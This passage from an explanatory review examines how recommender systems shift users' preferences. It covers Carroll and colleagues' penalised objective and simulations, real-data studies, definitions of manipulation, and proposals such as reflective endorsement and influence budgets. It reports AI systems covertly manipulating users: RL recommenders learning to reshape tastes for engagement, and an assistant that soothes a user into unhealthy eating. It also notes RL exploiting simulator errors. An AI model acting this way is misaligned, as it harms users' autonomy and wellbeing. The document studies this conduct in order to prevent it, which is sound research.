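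Of the systems described here, Pinterest's RecoMind comes closest to this approach, because its simulator keeps users' interests fixed, much like freezing their preferences at the start of a session. Freezing preferences works for a session because interests have little time to change. Over months, people would change even without the platform, so designers would need a default policy and a model of how each user would have developed under it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tried to learn such a model from data.

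## Carroll et al.'s method for predicting and penalising preference shifts

Carroll and colleagues (2022) use data that platforms already log to train a model of how users change, then use the model to simulate users' responses to a new recommender before its release. They compare the predicted preference shifts with shifts they are willing to trust, and include this comparison in the recommender's training objective.

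Unlike a path-specific objective, this method leaves the incentive to change users in place and adds a penalty meant to outweigh it, so its success depends on how accurate the user model is and how heavily designers weight the penalty.

### Inferring preferences from slates and choices

The training data are records of the slates that users saw and the item they chose from each. Carroll and colleagues describe an item by a list of numbers, x, and a user's preferences by a list of the same length, u. The user's score for the item is u·x, found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. If each list has two numbers, one for comedy and one for politics, a user with preferences (0.8, 0.6) gives a pure comedy clip, (1, 0), a score of 0.8. The user's engagement with a chosen item equals its score.

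For their choice model, Carroll and colleagues use a version of the conditional logit that allows a slate to contain more of one kind of item than another:

P(x | s, u) = s(x)·exp(τ·u·x) / Σ s(y)·exp(τ·u·y)

Here s(x) is the share of items in slate s that are of type x, and the sum runs over every type y. As before, τ describes how consistently the user chooses higher-scoring items. If the slate contains one item of each type, the shares cancel and give the earlier formula.

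A small neural network takes in a user's slates and choices so far and outputs a belief, which is a probability for each set of preferences the user might have at the next step. The choice model uses this belief and the next slate to predict the user's choice. Suppose the belief gives a 70% chance that the user is a football fan and a 30% chance that they are not. A fan would pick the football clip with probability 0.9, and a non-fan with probability 0.2. The predicted probability that the user picks the clip is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

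Training compares the prediction with the user's actual choice and adjusts the network to assign higher probability to such choices after similar histories. The choice model is fixed, so the network's predictions can improve only through better estimates of the user's preferences. These estimates are for the next step, so the network has to learn how people's preferences tend to change after the slates they have seen.

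This requires fewer assumptions than the simulations described so far, in which researchers specified in full how people change. Carroll and colleagues assume only the link between preferences and choices. They considered learning that link too, but the standard algorithm assumes that preferences change linearly and that researchers know how many hidden variables a user has, and neither is likely to be true of people.

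### Simulating a recommender before its release

Once trained, the network can predict how existing users would respond to a policy that they have never encountered:

1. The network takes in a user's real history and produces a belief about their next preferences.
2. The new policy chooses a slate.
3. The program draws a choice at random from the predicted probabilities.
4. It adds the slate and the choice to the history as though they were real, and returns to the first step.

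Repeating this many times for each user and averaging the results gives a forecast for the whole population. Designers could plot the forecasts for several policies side by side and see, for example, that one policy moves most users towards the same few topics.

The accuracy of the forecast depends on how varied the logged recommendations are. In the example with content A and B, suppose some past users saw B several times. The network could learn from these users that the chance of a click on B rises from 0.4 to 0.7, and predict what would happen to a user who saw B every time. If the old recommender was myopic and always showed A, the logs would contain no data on B, and the prediction would be a guess. Carroll and colleagues hope that real logs come from many different policies.

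Forecasts also start from users as they are today, after years of recommendations, so they miss any change that has already happened. Carroll and colleagues therefore train a second network to infer a user's initial preferences from later choices. A third network then predicts how those preferences would have developed under a different policy from the start. The third network lacks some information it needs, because the second recovers only the user's preferences and not other things that affect how they change, such as what the user expected to see. In tests, these reconstructed histories were somewhat less accurate than the other estimates.

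### Distance from a safe shift

To judge a predicted shift, designers need a baseline. Carroll and colleagues list some preference changes that they have reason to trust, which they call safe shifts, and treat large departures from them as a reason to investigate. They do not try to define which changes are good or bad. In an earlier version of the work, *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), they referred to a safe policy instead. Trusting shifts instead of policies lets designers include a baseline that may be impossible for any recommender to produce, such as no change at all.

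One of Carroll and colleagues' two safe shifts is no change at all, which uses the user's initial preferences as the standard throughout. They call this very crude, since people's tastes change for good reasons, and do not want a recommender to keep users' preferences from changing.

Their other standard is the natural preference shift, which is ideally how people's preferences would develop if they knew about all the available content and could choose freely among it. Nobody can collect data on such people, so Carroll and colleagues use the shift that would occur with a recommender that picks at random. Ashton and Franklin find the reasoning behind this promising but the execution lacking, and whether people should trust such shifts is partly an ethical question. Random recommendations also pose a practical problem. Most picks from a catalogue of millions of videos wouldn't interest the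 user, and few people would keep using such a feed for long enough to show how it changed them.

The distance between the shift under policy π and a safe shift is

D = Σ E[ u(t)·x(t) − u_safe(t)·x(t) ]

where x(t) is the item the user chooses at step t under policy π, u(t) is the user's preferences at that step, u_safe(t) is what those preferences would have been under the safe shift, and E is the expected value. In words, it is how much better the recommendations look to the users they produced than to the users who would have existed otherwise.

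In the running example, with clicks as the score, the distance from initial preferences is 0 if the system always shows A and 1.2 if it always shows B. The 1.2 is the number of clicks that come from changing the user.

D counts only the items the user chose and can be negative, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. If a music recommender never showed its users any jazz, a loss of interest in jazz would add nothing to D. D is negative when the recommendations would have suited the safe preferences better than users' actual ones.

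### The penalised objective

The new training objective is engagement minus a weighted distance from each safe shift. Since each distance contains the engagement term, the whole expression simplifies to a sum that the recommender should make as large as possible:

Σ E[ u(t)·x(t) + w₁·u(0)·x(t) + w₂·u_rnd(t)·x(t) ]

Here u(0) is the user's initial preferences, u_rnd(t) is their preferences after a natural shift, meaning the shift that would occur under random recommendations, and w₁ and w₂ are weights that designers choose. The recommender does best when its choices would satisfy both of these sets of preferences as well as the user's current ones. Carroll and colleagues give all three equal weight. They describe this as hedging their bets, because they do not know which standard is right but are confident that there should be some penalty for changing people's preferences, whereas current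 systems assume a penalty of zero.

The weights matter a great deal. Take the running example with only the initial preferences as a safe shift, and write w for their weight. The two plans score

- B every time: 3.2 + 2.0w
- A every time: 2.5 + 2.5w

The penalty prevents the shift only if w is greater than 1.4. With equal weights (w = 1), the recommender still creates a taste for B, because doing so scores 5.2 and not doing so scores 5.0.

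The necessary weight also depends on facts about the user that designers may not know. If repeated showings raised the chance of a click on B to 0.9 instead of 0.7, w would have to exceed 3. A penalty tuned to stop weak shifts could therefore fail against strong ones, which bring in more engagement. A longer horizon also raises the necessary weight. Over 30 steps, w must exceed 1.9 to prevent the original shift. Farquhar and colleagues' frozen preferences avoid this problem because they do not depend on a weight.

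Adding natural shifts makes the penalty weaker in this example. Judged by natural preferences, as with Farquhar and colleagues' random default, showing B every time is worth 2.9 clicks and showing A every time is worth 2.5. With all three terms weighted equally, B scores 8.1 and A scores 7.5. Designers who raised the weights on both safe shifts together would have to set them above 8 to prevent the change. The two standards reinforce each other only when the recommender moves users' preferences away from both.

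### The simulated users

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. The simulation represents each user's preferences and each item as directions on a circle. An item's score for a user is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so it is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

The researchers varied τ, which controls how consistently users choose, so that some preferences would produce higher scores than others. Users with preferences near 80° choose fairly randomly (τ = 1), while users near 270° choose much more consistently (τ = 4). Given an evenly mixed slate, the choice model implies an average score of about 0.45 for a user at 80° and 0.86 for a user at 270°. The simulation therefore builds in Russell's suggestion from *Human Compatible* that a recommender can gain by making people more predictable, in this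 case by moving them to 270°.

All the users start with preferences near 130°. These preferences change according to a rule taken from an economic theory of how people choose their own preferences. At each step, users tend to adopt preferences they expect will be easier to satisfy, while giving some weight to the ones they already have. They also expect future slates to exaggerate whatever is most common in the current slate. If a recommender fills its slates with content near 270°, users come to expect more of that content, and liking it becomes convenient.

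The logs consist of 10,000 trajectories of ten steps each, of which 7,500 were used to train the networks. Carroll and colleagues designed the policies behind these logs to be similar, but not identical, to the random recommender. Half of the trajectories came from a policy that picked among many slates, each concentrated on one kind of content. The other half came from a policy that showed an evenly mixed slate 80% of the time. The random recommender always shows that mixed slate, so about 40% of the logged slates matched it. The networks later predicted natural preference shifts accurately for a group of 1,000 users, but they had a lot of relevant data to learn from, and Kuaishou or YouTube would have very little.

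The recommenders in the experiment could choose among only six slates, each weighted towards a different part of the circle, and the evenly mixed slate was not among them. A recommender could therefore avoid shifting its users' preferences only by alternating between slates that pushed them in different directions.

### Results with the true users

Carroll and colleagues first trained and evaluated recommenders directly on the simulated users, whose preferences they calculated exactly. The table gives total scores, averaged over 1,000 trajectories.

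| Recommender | Engagement | Judged by initial preferences | Judged by natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| RL | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| RL, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Unpenalised RL got the most engagement and moved users furthest, gathering them in one small part of the circle. The myopic recommender had a similar but weaker effect. Both pushed users towards 270°, whereas users shown random slates drifted the other way, towards 80°. This explains the negative scores, since an item at 270° scores about −0.77 with someone whose preferences are still at 130°, and −0.98 with someone at 80°. Both safe shifts therefore opposed the recommenders' influence, unlike in the example of A and B.

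The penalty greatly reduced the shift. The sum in the last column is weak evidence of this, because penalised RL was trained to maximise that sum, so a high score mainly shows that the training worked. The two middle columns are more informative, as are the researchers' plots of users' preferences, in which the penalised recommender's users stayed closer to both safe shifts. The simulation could not show whether those users were better off.

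Penalised RL produced about 30% less engagement than unpenalised RL. No company would voluntarily accept a loss that large, since Kuaishou counts even a 0.1% change in time spent as significant. But the engagement score doesn't measure time or clicks, and there are reasons to think the 30% figure overstates what a platform would lose.

Carroll and colleagues designed a setting in which a recommender gains a lot by changing users' preferences. RL outperformed the myopic recommender by 31% in this setting, whereas at Pinterest the corresponding gain in saves was under 4%. A platform that gains little from changing its users' preferences could stop without losing much. Many platforms also use myopic recommenders, and penalised RL performed only about 8% worse than the unpenalised myopic recommender.

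Some of the loss also comes from the form of the penalty. Penalised RL's recommendations would have scored 6.21 with users who had kept their initial preferences but scored 5.28 with its actual users, so the distance from initial preferences was negative. In effect, the recommender kept catering to preferences that users had partly abandoned, because two-thirds of the weight in its objective went to preferences other than their current ones. A smaller weight on those other preferences might have prevented most of the shift with less loss, but Carroll and colleagues report results only for equal weights.

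Penalised myopic training did surprisingly well, earning more engagement than ordinary myopic training and scoring higher by both safe standards. Carroll and colleagues give this result little weight because a myopic recommender optimises the penalised objective one step at a time, without accounting for where its users end up, which makes its behaviour somewhat arbitrary. Still, it would be the easiest version to try for a platform that already trains myopically.

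### Results with the learned model

A platform could not calculate its users' preferences exactly, and it might not want to train an unproven recommender on real people. Carroll and colleagues therefore repeated the RL experiment using the learned model both to simulate users for training and to evaluate the results. The next table compares the model's estimates with the true values.

| Recommender | Engagement: true / estimated | Judged by natural preferences: true / estimated | Sum: true / estimated |
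|---|---|---|---|
| RL, trained on the true users | 7.49 / 5.58 | −1.09 / 2.05 | 6.33 / 8.91 |
| Penalised RL, trained on the true users | 5.28 / 5.42 | 4.57 / 3.88 | 16.05 / 14.87 |
| RL, trained in the learned simulator | 6.40 / 6.49 | −1.83 / 1.48 | 3.36 / 7.17 |
| Penalised RL, trained in the learned simulator | 5.48 / 5.78 | 4.43 / 4.41 | 15.52 / 15.15 |

Encouragingly, the recommender in the last row, which trained with the penalty and only in the learned simulator, had a true sum of 15.52, almost as high as when it trained on the true users. Without the penalty, the sum was 3.36. RL often exploits errors in a simulator, as OneRec's training did with its reward model, but there is little sign of that here.

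The model was less reliable for evaluating recommenders. It estimated that unpenalised RL would score 2.05 by natural preferences, but the true score was −1.09. An engineer relying on that estimate would have thought that people with natural preferences would quite like the recommendations, when they would have disliked them. The estimate is about the same as the myopic recommender's true score.

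The model's errors also tended to favour the unpenalised recommenders, which were the most important to detect. It overstated the sum for both of them, by 2.58 and 3.81, and understated it for both penalised ones. This is probably because unpenalised RL shifted users towards preferences that few people in the logs had held, so the model had little data on them. The same would probably happen on a real platform, since the logs would not cover the effects of a recommender that changes people in a new way.

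Carroll and colleagues emphasise that the model kept the recommenders in the right order. It correctly ranked both penalised recommenders well above both unpenalised ones, which is the most important comparison, but it reversed the order of the two penalised recommenders, whose true scores were close. A platform could use such a model to reject a policy that is much worse than the alternatives, but not to choose between similar policies or to check whether a policy meets a fixed standard.

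The model also underestimated how much the penalty would reduce engagement. For recommenders trained on the true users, it predicted a 3% reduction, but the actual reduction was 30%. For those trained in the simulator, which is what a platform would use, it predicted 11% and the actual reduction was 14%. A company could detect this error after release by measuring engagement, but it would have no similar way to check the estimates of natural preferences.

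### When the choice model is wrong

These results depend on the choice model being correct. Carroll and colleagues gave their networks the exact formula the simulated users followed, including how τ varied around the circle. Without that formula, the earlier problem of telling strong preferences from consistent choices also applies to changes over time.

Suppose a user picks cookery videos over sport 73% of the time in January and 88% of the time in June. With two items in the slate, the conditional logit gives the share as

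1 / (1 + exp(−τ·g))

where g is the gap between the two scores. A share of 73% requires τ·g to be about 1, and a share of 88% requires it to be about 2. The user may have come to prefer cookery more strongly, so that the gap doubled from 1 to 2 while τ stayed at 1. Or the gap may have stayed at 1 while τ doubled, which means that the user's tastes are the same but their choices have become less random. This could happen if the platform introduced clearer titles, or if the user just became used to the app.

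The same clicks can bring a recommender a heavy penalty or none, depending on which explanation the model uses. With sport's score fixed at 0, a doubling of the gap means that cookery's score rose from 1 to 2. The user's choices in June are then worth 0.88 × 2 = 1.76 by their new preferences and 0.88 by their old ones, so the distance from initial preferences is 0.88 per choice. If τ doubled instead, the distance is 0.

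More data on the same two items would not help, because both explanations predict the same choices, but data on a third item might. Doubling τ doubles the gaps between all the items, so if the gap between news and sport had not changed, the user's taste for cookery must have changed. If all the gaps had doubled, the ambiguity would remain. The simulation avoids the problem by fixing the strength of everyone's preferences, so users can change what they like but not how much they like it.

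Carroll and colleagues tested their method with a partly wrong choice model. They gave the networks an inaccurate curve for how τ varies with preferences, and the estimates stayed close to those from exact inference with full knowledge of the users. Larger errors in the curve led to worse estimates. A wrong choice model also made the networks worse at predicting choices in unseen data, so engineers could compare candidate models and keep the one that predicts best.

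That procedure can eliminate only models that predict choices badly, so it cannot choose between two explanations that fit equally well, as in the cookery example. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that different estimates of preferences can imply exactly the same choices. They did not find this to be a problem in their experiments, where the networks' estimates had to take the form of a few smooth peaks on a circle. That form suited the simulated users, but nobody knows what form would suit real people.

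Another way to identify preferences is to make stronger assumptions about how they change. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) uses a model with biased assimilation, people's tendency to move towards content they are already inclined to like. It gives conditions under which a recommender can infer someone's initial preferences from their reactions, even though every recommendation changes their preferences. The paper also proposes an algorithm that, given those initial preferences, mixes content to keep them roughly unchanged, provided the catalogue is varied enough.

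In the same model, a recommender that ignores its effects on users may need to know very little about them. It can do well with a single user by finding any item the user leans towards rather than against and showing it repeatedly. But all of these results depend on an assumed rule for how preferences change. Nobody knows the rule for real people, so Carroll and colleagues wanted to learn it from data.

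### The closest tests on real data

Carroll and colleagues present their work as a first step in an idealised setting. They expect real people to change in more complicated ways, for example because their beliefs about the world change, and think that learning these patterns might take much more data and more variety in it. They also point out that by "preferences" they mean only whatever explains a person's choice at one moment. The simulated users must choose something from every slate, so they can neither ignore a bad slate nor leave. An option to choose nothing would be easy to add, but the experiments do not include one.

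Later studies have used data from real people, but none appears to have tested the full method. Zhu and colleagues come closest. In one experiment, they fitted a user model to logs from games made by the Chinese company NetEase and trained an RL recommender against this model to maximise clicks. They compared this recommender with one that ranked items by users' initial preferences.

| Recommender | Click rate | Share of clicks on initial favourites | Preference Shift |
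|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by initial preferences | 0.44 | 99.98% | 0.65 |
| RL | 0.55 | 56.8% | 0.77 |

RL raised the click rate by about a quarter, but the rate of clicks on users' initial favourites fell from 0.44 to 0.31, so it did more than add clicks on unfamiliar items. The last column measures how far users' ranking of their favourite items moved, from 0 for no change to 1 for a completely different list. Most of that movement also occurred under the recommender that followed initial preferences, so RL accounts for only 0.12 of the 0.77. Without this comparison, the whole shift would have seemed to be caused by RL, which supports Carroll and colleagues' insistence on measuring against a baseline.

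Zhu and colleagues draw too strong a conclusion from such experiments when they say that real users can be manipulated. The experiments simulated users with a neural network trained on real players' clicks. The RL recommender may have learned ways to get clicks from the network that would not work on real players, and nobody tested it on them.

Other researchers have looked for preference shifts in existing logs. *Causal Disentangled Recommendation Against User Preference Shifts* (2023) describes a system that tracks how people's tastes change. One reader in its data suddenly lost interest in children's books. A child may have grown up, or the recommendations may have changed, but the system can keep up with the reader's tastes without identifying the cause. A later paper, *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024), notes that this work deals mainly with shifts with outside causes,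 and contrasts it with Carroll and colleagues' attempt to estimate the effect of the recommendations themselves.

In *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, Rystrøm (2023) asked whether Amazon had made it harder for readers to change their preferences. He used about 51 million book ratings from 1998 to 2018 and a measure called Barrier-to-Exit. Barrier-to-Exit applies when a reader goes from rating a category unusually high to rating it unusually low, by their own recent standards, and it adds up the strength of their ratings in between. A high total means the reader gave the system a lot of further evidence of their old taste before the new one became clear.

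Barrier-to-Exit rose over the twenty years, even after Rystrøm allowed for how many books people rated. He cautions that the measure is defined only for people who changed their preferences, which left 50,626 readers out of roughly 15 million, and that with so much data even a small trend would be statistically significant. The ratings also do not record what Amazon recommended, so the rise could have come from changes in the readers, the books or the habit of rating things online. Nobody could use this dataset for Carroll and colleagues' method, because that method requires the slates as well as the choices. Platforms have those records but seldom publish them.

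In *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), several of them from Meta, look for policies that balance clicks against the consumption of harmful content, given that recommendations change what people want. In a simulation that started from real data on films, their policies did better than the alternatives on clicks and harm together. Designers who use this approach do not have to decide which preference shifts are safe or estimate natural preferences, but they must specify in advance which content is harmful. The approach would not detect a shift from one harmless interest to another, however large.

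A company could fairly easily test the predictive half of Carroll and colleagues' method. It would train the user model on old logs, use it to predict what people will choose under a new policy, and compare the predictions with the results of an ordinary A/B test of that policy. Carroll and colleagues suggest that accurate predictions of behaviour would give some confidence in the model's estimates of preferences. Accurate predictions would be good evidence that the model captures how recommendations change clicks, but the cookery example shows that a model can predict every click correctly and still be wrong about whether the user's preferences have changed.

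## Proposals for telling acceptable influence from manipulation

All these remedies need someone to decide which changes in users are unwanted. Farquhar and colleagues leave this to whoever labels parts of a person "delicate", and Carroll, Dragan and colleagues to whoever chooses which preference shifts count as "safe".

Click data cannot distinguish acceptable influence from manipulation. Suppose content B is flamenco for one user and clips of people winning bets for another, with the same click probabilities as before, 0.4 the first time and 0.7 after that. A recommender that shows B every time gives both users a taste for it. Most people would be glad for the flamenco fan and worried about the betting fan, but both users produce the same engagement and have moved the same distance from their original tastes.

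### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll, Chan and colleagues reviewed definitions of manipulation and found that they draw on four criteria: whether the system has an incentive to change the person, whether it intends to, whether the person is unaware of the attempt, and whether the change does harm.

A long-horizon recommender has an incentive to show B whether B is flamenco or betting. An incentive is not enough for manipulation, and it is not strictly necessary, because an untrained system choosing at random could, with a tiny probability, act exactly as a manipulator would. Carroll, Chan and colleagues still consider incentives crucial for prevention because they expect incentives to cause much of the manipulation that systems learn in practice.

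Requiring intent separates systematic behaviour from accidents. If a recommender shows someone a harmful video while exploring at random, calling it a manipulator seems too strong, even if its reward happens to favour the video. But evidence of intent is hard to find. Some definitions require the system to foresee the result of its action, but the recommender in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation stored only a table of values, with no explicit forecast of anyone's opinions.

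The behavioural test from Ward and colleagues avoids this problem because it checks only whether the system would act differently if the outcome were guaranteed. If the user were certain to acquire the taste for B after the first step, whatever they saw, the recommender could show A once and B four times. That would yield 0.5 + 4 × 0.7 = 3.3 clicks, more than the 3.2 from showing B every time. A long-horizon recommender that starts with B therefore intends to create the taste, while a myopic one that shows B only after a friend has introduced it does not. Researchers could run this test in a simulator, where they can change how users respond, but they could hardly run it on a live platform.

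Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll, Chan and colleagues call influence persuasion if people know about it and accept it, and coercion if people know about it but do not accept it. They think manipulation probably requires covertness, because people cannot consent to influence they do not notice and may fail to resist it.

Almost every feed is covert in this sense, because few users know how a recommender ranks videos, and even its engineers may not know what strategies it has learned. A narrower definition in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper about chatbots, requires the system's objective to be hidden from the user. That would arguably exclude many feeds, because most people know that platforms want their attention. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) calls covertness a good proxy for manipulation but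 warns that relying on it can backfire.

Awareness may also protect people less than this criterion suggests. In the Harvard Gazette's *‘Lately, my algorithm is trash’* (September 2026), Emily Weinstein, who interviews teenagers about technology, says understanding how feeds work does not make people immune to them.

The remaining criterion is harm, which one definition says an action causes if the person would have been better off overall without it. For the betting fan, money lost measures harm regardless of anyone's opinion of betting, but most changes in what people watch have no such measure. Manipulation may also not require harm. For example, changing the default on organ-donor forms raises registrations by exploiting inertia, and many people approve of the result.

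Some researchers, including Kasirzadeh and Evans, count all intentional influence as manipulation, whether or not it causes harm. The advantage is that nobody has to rank other people's tastes, and a platform cannot excuse itself by claiming that its users are better off. But this definition would also count it as manipulation when a recommender gets someone interested in mathematics at their own request.

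The criteria of incentive, intent and covertness do not distinguish the flamenco fan from the betting fan. Only harm does, and click logs contain less evidence about harm than about the other three criteria.

### Respect for reflective choice

Cass Sunstein, a law professor who contributed to the same Harvard Gazette article, judges influence by how it works. He defines manipulation as influence that "fails to respect people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". He says manipulators exploit missing information or biases such as unrealistic optimism, limited attention and a focus on the short term. He does not object to personalisation itself, and is grateful when an algorithm alerts him to a new book on constitutional law.

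This criterion can distinguish the two users without ranking flamenco above betting. If the betting clips showed only wins, they exploited the viewer's ignorance of the losses, and perhaps the viewer's optimism. The flamenco fan heard the music itself and had all the information that mattered.

The criterion is harder to apply when people don't deliberate. Someone may come to love flamenco because a feed played it until it sounded familiar. Autoplay exploits limited attention whatever the video contains, so the criterion, read strictly, would rule out the feed's design in both cases.

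Still, a platform could test part of what Sunstein describes. It could give a random half of its users the missing facts, such as how much money bettors usually lose, or a pause before the next clip. If their interest in betting clips fell well below that of the other half, the taste probably depended on ignorance or haste. If their interest held up under both changes, it would be harder to call the taste a product of manipulation.

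### When preferences depend on the system's actions

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* extends the Markov decision process to people whose judgement changes. Alongside the ordinary state s, the model has a cognitive state θ, which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how a person judges an action. The system's action a can change both, with probabilities given by

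T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

where s′ and θ′ are the states at the next step. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′), so the same recommendation can have one value for the person before a change and another afterwards. Simply adding θ to the state of an ordinary model would not solve the problem, because designers would still have to decide which version of the person judges each action.

In one example, a system can show a man conspiracy videos or do nothing. The videos turn him into a conspiracy theorist, and he stops being one if the system does nothing.

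| Who judges | Doing nothing | Showing the videos |
|---|---|---|
| The man as he was before | 10 | −100 |
| The man as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Another example has the same numbers. An AI trainer can urge a tired woman to exercise or leave her alone. She hates these nudges when tired, but once energised she wants the trainer to nudge her, even on days when she will not feel like it. Many people would want the system to leave the man alone but might want it to nudge the woman. Any rule that uses only the numbers has to treat the two cases alike.

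One reply is that the model must have left out whatever distinguishes the two cases. The paper agrees but argues that designers are unlikely ever to be able to collect and record everything relevant. It compares eight objectives that designers might use rather than judge each case separately. In the table, r(θ, t) is the value that a person in state θ places on what happens at step t, and "natural" means how the person would have developed if the system had done nothing.

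| Whose judgement counts | What the system maximises | A failure |
|---|---|---|
| The current self | Σ r(θ(t), t) | Converts the man if the horizon is at least three steps |
| The final self | Σ r(θ(end), t) | Converts him even with a horizon of one step |
| The initial self | Σ r(θ(0), t) | Keeps an existing conspiracy theorist as he is |
| The natural self | Σ E[r(θ_nat(t), t)] | Cannot help people improve on their natural development |
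| The current self, with no influence allowed | Σ r(θ(t), t), while θ develops naturally | Often permits only doing nothing |
| The current self, one step ahead | r(θ(t), t) | Favours clickbait |
| One privileged self, θ* | Σ r(θ*, t) | Someone has to choose θ* |
| Every self the person could become | No self does worse than if the system did nothing | Often permits only doing nothing |

One proposal is to score each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment and add up the scores, which is roughly what a recommender trained on total clicks does. Over three steps, showing the videos scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while doing nothing scores 30. These numbers could support the claim that the man is better off converted only if his scores before and after are on the same scale. If he foresaw the comparison, he might report −1,000 to protect himself, and his later self could report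 1,000 in response.

The paper also analyzes this objective in a simplified model with one irreversible change. It proves that causing the change is optimal over a long enough horizon if the average reward attainable in the long run is higher after the change than without it. For both the flamenco fan and the betting fan, that average is 0.7 after the change and 0.5 without it.

Judging by the initial self can still leave a reason to change someone, as an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although the life would make him unhappy. An assistant that serves this ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there after he has come to hate it. Judging by his natural self gives the same result, because without the assistant he would have kept the ambition.

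Both objectives also lead the system to recommend clickbait in a case where it gradually destroys the user's trust in the feed. They score each item as the user would have while still trusting the feed, so the score never reflects the loss of trust. Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific objective has the same weakness if trust counts as delicate. It doesn't deter clickbait that disappoints people unless they leave because of it.

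The last objective in the table is the most cautious. It permits influence only if every version of the person likes the system's behaviour at least as much as they would like it doing nothing. Among the policies that meet this condition, it selects one that cannot be improved for any version without making another worse off. The best argument for it is that it harms no version of the person by that version's own standards, yet still allows changes that every version welcomes.

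It permits very little in the running example, though. Let k be the average number of times that a policy shows B in five steps. The policy is worth 2.5 − 0.1k clicks by the user's original tastes and 2.5 + 0.2k by the new tastes. If "doing nothing" means a random feed, the baseline has k = 2.5. A policy that shows B more often than this is worse than the baseline by the original tastes, and one that shows B less often is worse by the new tastes. Only policies that show B half the time on average can pass, however well the recommender knows the user. With any other baseline, a policy can pass only if it shows B as often on average as the baseline does, because each extra showing lowers the policy's value by the original tastes and raises it by the new ones.

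The paper concludes that designers must either accept this much caution or make contested judgements about which influence is acceptable. It adds that people help each other in acceptable ways without having solved the problem, and that AI systems might too.

### Letting users judge afterwards

One natural proposal is to let people judge for themselves whether a change was good after they have lived with it. Someone who has never listened to flamenco cannot know what it is like to love it, so their earlier judgement is less informed. People often thank teachers for changes they resisted at the time. This approach also keeps platforms and governments from deciding what people should enjoy.

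*Constructive Alignment* turns this idea into a constraint, which it calls reflective endorsement:

D(τ; θ(T)) ≤ ε

Here τ is the whole history of the interaction, θ(T) is the person's preferences at the end, D is how dissatisfied they then are with what happened, and ε is the most dissatisfaction the designers will tolerate.

The objection is that the system itself partly produces θ(T). In an example from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, a woman with health problems asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant, trained to maximise her future satisfaction, learns that soothing her worries works better than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, so she would pass the endorsement test, although her earlier self would have been horrified. The betting fan might pass it too, since five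 showings of B are worth 3.5 clicks under the fan's final tastes. A recommender that changes people thoroughly will do better on this test than one that leaves them with doubts.

The circularity affects approval much more than regret. If a system benefits when people approve of what it did to them, it may have caused that approval, but regret goes against its influence. A platform that asked users about their past month could therefore learn more from those who wished they had spent it differently than from those who were content. Asking people after several weeks away from the feed might also help, although a lasting change would survive the break.

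Another option is to ask people beforehand what they want. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest that Meta could ask people how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month and have the recommender take the answer into account. They would also ask people for approval after a change. People can answer such questions without knowing exactly what they will come to like. For example, someone might welcome new music but refuse anything to do with betting. This is the kind of preference about preferences that Ashton and Franklin want systems to learn. Asking beforehand lets people rule out some changes to their tastes while leaving room for others.

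Platforms would have a conflict of interest in collecting the answers, because many people might ask to spend less time on the platform. Carroll, Chan and colleagues add that respecting some wishes may be unethical, so judgement would still be needed. Earlier influence could also have shaped the person answering. For example, a conspiracy theorist asked beforehand may request more conspiracy videos.

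### Budgets for influence

*Constructive Alignment* also proposes limiting how much a system may change people, whether or not they approve. It compares a person's expected preferences under the recommender's policy π with their expected preferences under a baseline policy π₀:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ(t)], E_π₀[θ(t)])

where d is some measure of distance and E is the expected value. The policy must then satisfy two limits,

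Σ Δ(t) ≤ K and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step t

where K is the total budget and δ is the cap for a single step.

A budget that caps how far a recommender can shift users' preferences would reduce the damage from mistakes without requiring anyone to decide which shifts are acceptable. It would also add the limit on drift that path-specific objectives lack.

The formulas need some repair. The cap is meant to limit how quickly preferences change, but it limits their distance from the baseline. It therefore allows a sudden jump just smaller than δ but rules out a gradual change that eventually exceeds δ. To limit speed, designers would have to compare preferences at each step with those at the step before. The total has a similar problem because it counts a lasting change again at every step, so a lifelong love of flamenco would eventually exceed any fixed budget, while a large but brief obsession might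 not.

Averages can also hide changes. A recommender that pushed half its users to the left and half to the right could leave expected preferences unchanged when averaged across the whole population. Calculating Δ separately for each user would catch this.

The choice of baseline matters even more than these details. In the next table, the preference state is the user's chance of clicking on B, and the distance is the difference between that chance and the chance under the baseline over five steps.

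| What the recommender shows | Baseline: A every time (largest gap / total) | Baseline: random feed (largest gap / total) |
|---|---|---|
| A every time | 0 / 0 | 0.28 / 0.92 |
| B every time | 0.30 / 1.20 | 0.15 / 0.28 |

Suppose the cap is 0.2 and the total budget is 0.5. If the baseline is a feed that shows only A, always showing B breaks both limits. If the baseline is a random feed, always showing B stays within both limits, but always showing A breaks both, even though it leaves the user's tastes unchanged. Under either baseline, the result is the same for flamenco as for betting.

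*Constructive Alignment* proposes another constraint, epistemic integrity, that could distinguish acceptable influence from manipulation. It requires that errors in the factual beliefs behind a person's preferences not be expected to grow. Clips that show only wins would violate it if they led viewers to overestimate their chances, even if every clip were genuine. Beliefs about odds can be right or wrong, so a platform could measure them with a short survey much more easily than it could measure preferences. The constraint would still allow content that is compelling without misleading anyone.

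The paper leaves the baseline and the size of the budget open. It suggests minimal intervention as the baseline in some settings, but in education the baseline might be a human tutor. It also concedes that no intervention is a poor baseline for people already addicted, because helping them stop would count against the system's budget. Carroll, Chan and colleagues list other possible meanings of "no recommender", including a chronological feed, a competitor's recommender and no platform at all.

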